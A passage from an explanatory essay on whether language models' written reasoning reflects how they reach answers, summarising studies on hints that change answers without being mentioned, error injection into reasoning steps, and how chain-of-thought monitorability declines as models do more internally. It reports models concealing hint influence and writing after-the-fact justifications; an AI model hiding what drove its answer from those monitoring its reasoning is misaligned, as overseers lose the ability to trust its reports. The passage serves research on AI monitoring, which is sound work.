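| Hint | With the hint | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect, through the text, is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The total effect is 0.70, and the remaining 0.10 comes from the combination of hint and text.

Zaman and Srivastava found that in three small open models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Earlier studies had treated such omissions as evidence that the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. But for the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three models on all three datasets, so the hint had changed the text in ways that affected the answer.

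Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the hint and the model. The direct effect was usually larger when the prompt's metadata contained the answer, and the indirect effect when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options in earlier examples. For the professor's hint, the direct effect was larger in Gemma 3 4B on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger in Llama 3 8B on two. In Qwen 3 32B, which was trained to reason at length, the text the model wrote after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

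These results show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text describes how the model chose the answer. Suppose the model settles on the hinted option as soon as it reads the hint, then writes a justification that ends with that option. Copying the justification into a prompt without the hint would probably still produce the hinted answer, so the indirect effect would be large even though the model invented the reasons afterwards. The measurements are also imperfect, because the language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions in a manual check. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts without any of the hint's words, and those findings didn't change.

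### Changing single steps

Other studies edit the model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts an error into one step, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue from there. The error carried through to the answer in 22% of cases on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and in 41% on BBH, which has harder reasoning tasks. The written steps therefore seem to matter more when the model can't recall the answer. The rate also varied sevenfold among 29 MMLU subjects.

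If an error in the text doesn't carry through to the answer, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the error in a later step. Such a correction is a form of compensation, like the compensation between layers, but it happens in the written text. A model trained for reasoning passed on fewer errors than the others because it checked its own work, so its low rate doesn't mean that its text is unimportant. As with layers, one step can have a small total effect even if the text as a whole plays a large role.

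Individual reasoning steps seem to matter less when the prompt contains a hint. In a test with 100 questions, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds at least one consequential step in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with one. We would expect this if the hint affects the answer mainly without going through the written reasoning, but the hint could also affect many steps at once, so that no single step is decisive.

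The two paths may overlap inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. Intervening on these features had similar effects in both cases. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect on the answer's probability was 0.77, compared with at most 0.041 for other sets of features. So even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, much of the calculation may be the same as when the model answers directly.

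### What models can do without the text

To find out how much a model can do without written reasoning, researchers can prevent it from writing any and see whether its answer is still correct. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between answers with and without reasoning. In 16 of them, the original researchers had asked for just the answer, but nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning anyway.

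Ariel and colleagues instead began the answer for the model and cut the model off after a few words. The most accurate of 36 models scored 2.7 percentage points higher with written reasoning than when asked to answer without it, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer this way. From requests alone, researchers would have concluded that this model hardly needs its reasoning. Forcing an answer is also a replacement, and the unfamiliar format may itself lower accuracy, apart from the loss of reasoning. Developers of the leading models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so outside researchers often can't measure the effect that passes through it.

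The difficulty of the task also matters. Dhoot's *where does hint following and concealment arise a case study* tested eleven models and found that they readily followed simple hints, but had to work through a hint in writing if using it required calculation. A monitor who reads the text is therefore more likely to notice influences that the model can't process in its layers alone.

That protection weakens as models can do more in their layers. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning text contains. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict ordinary text better, solved more problems without writing, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement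 learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

They call both measures imperfect proxies, and neither is a direct effect in the sense used above. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on that text when it does write it, just as layer B in the baseball example can add 2.6 but normally adds 1. Researchers still have to combine prompts and reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava did, to measure how much of the prompt's effect bypasses the text in ordinary use.

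A forum post from December 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and calls for all leading companies to publish this relationship for their models. This correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from perplexity itself. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and also more layers, which allow more calculation before each word, so size may cause both the lower perplexity and the greater ability.
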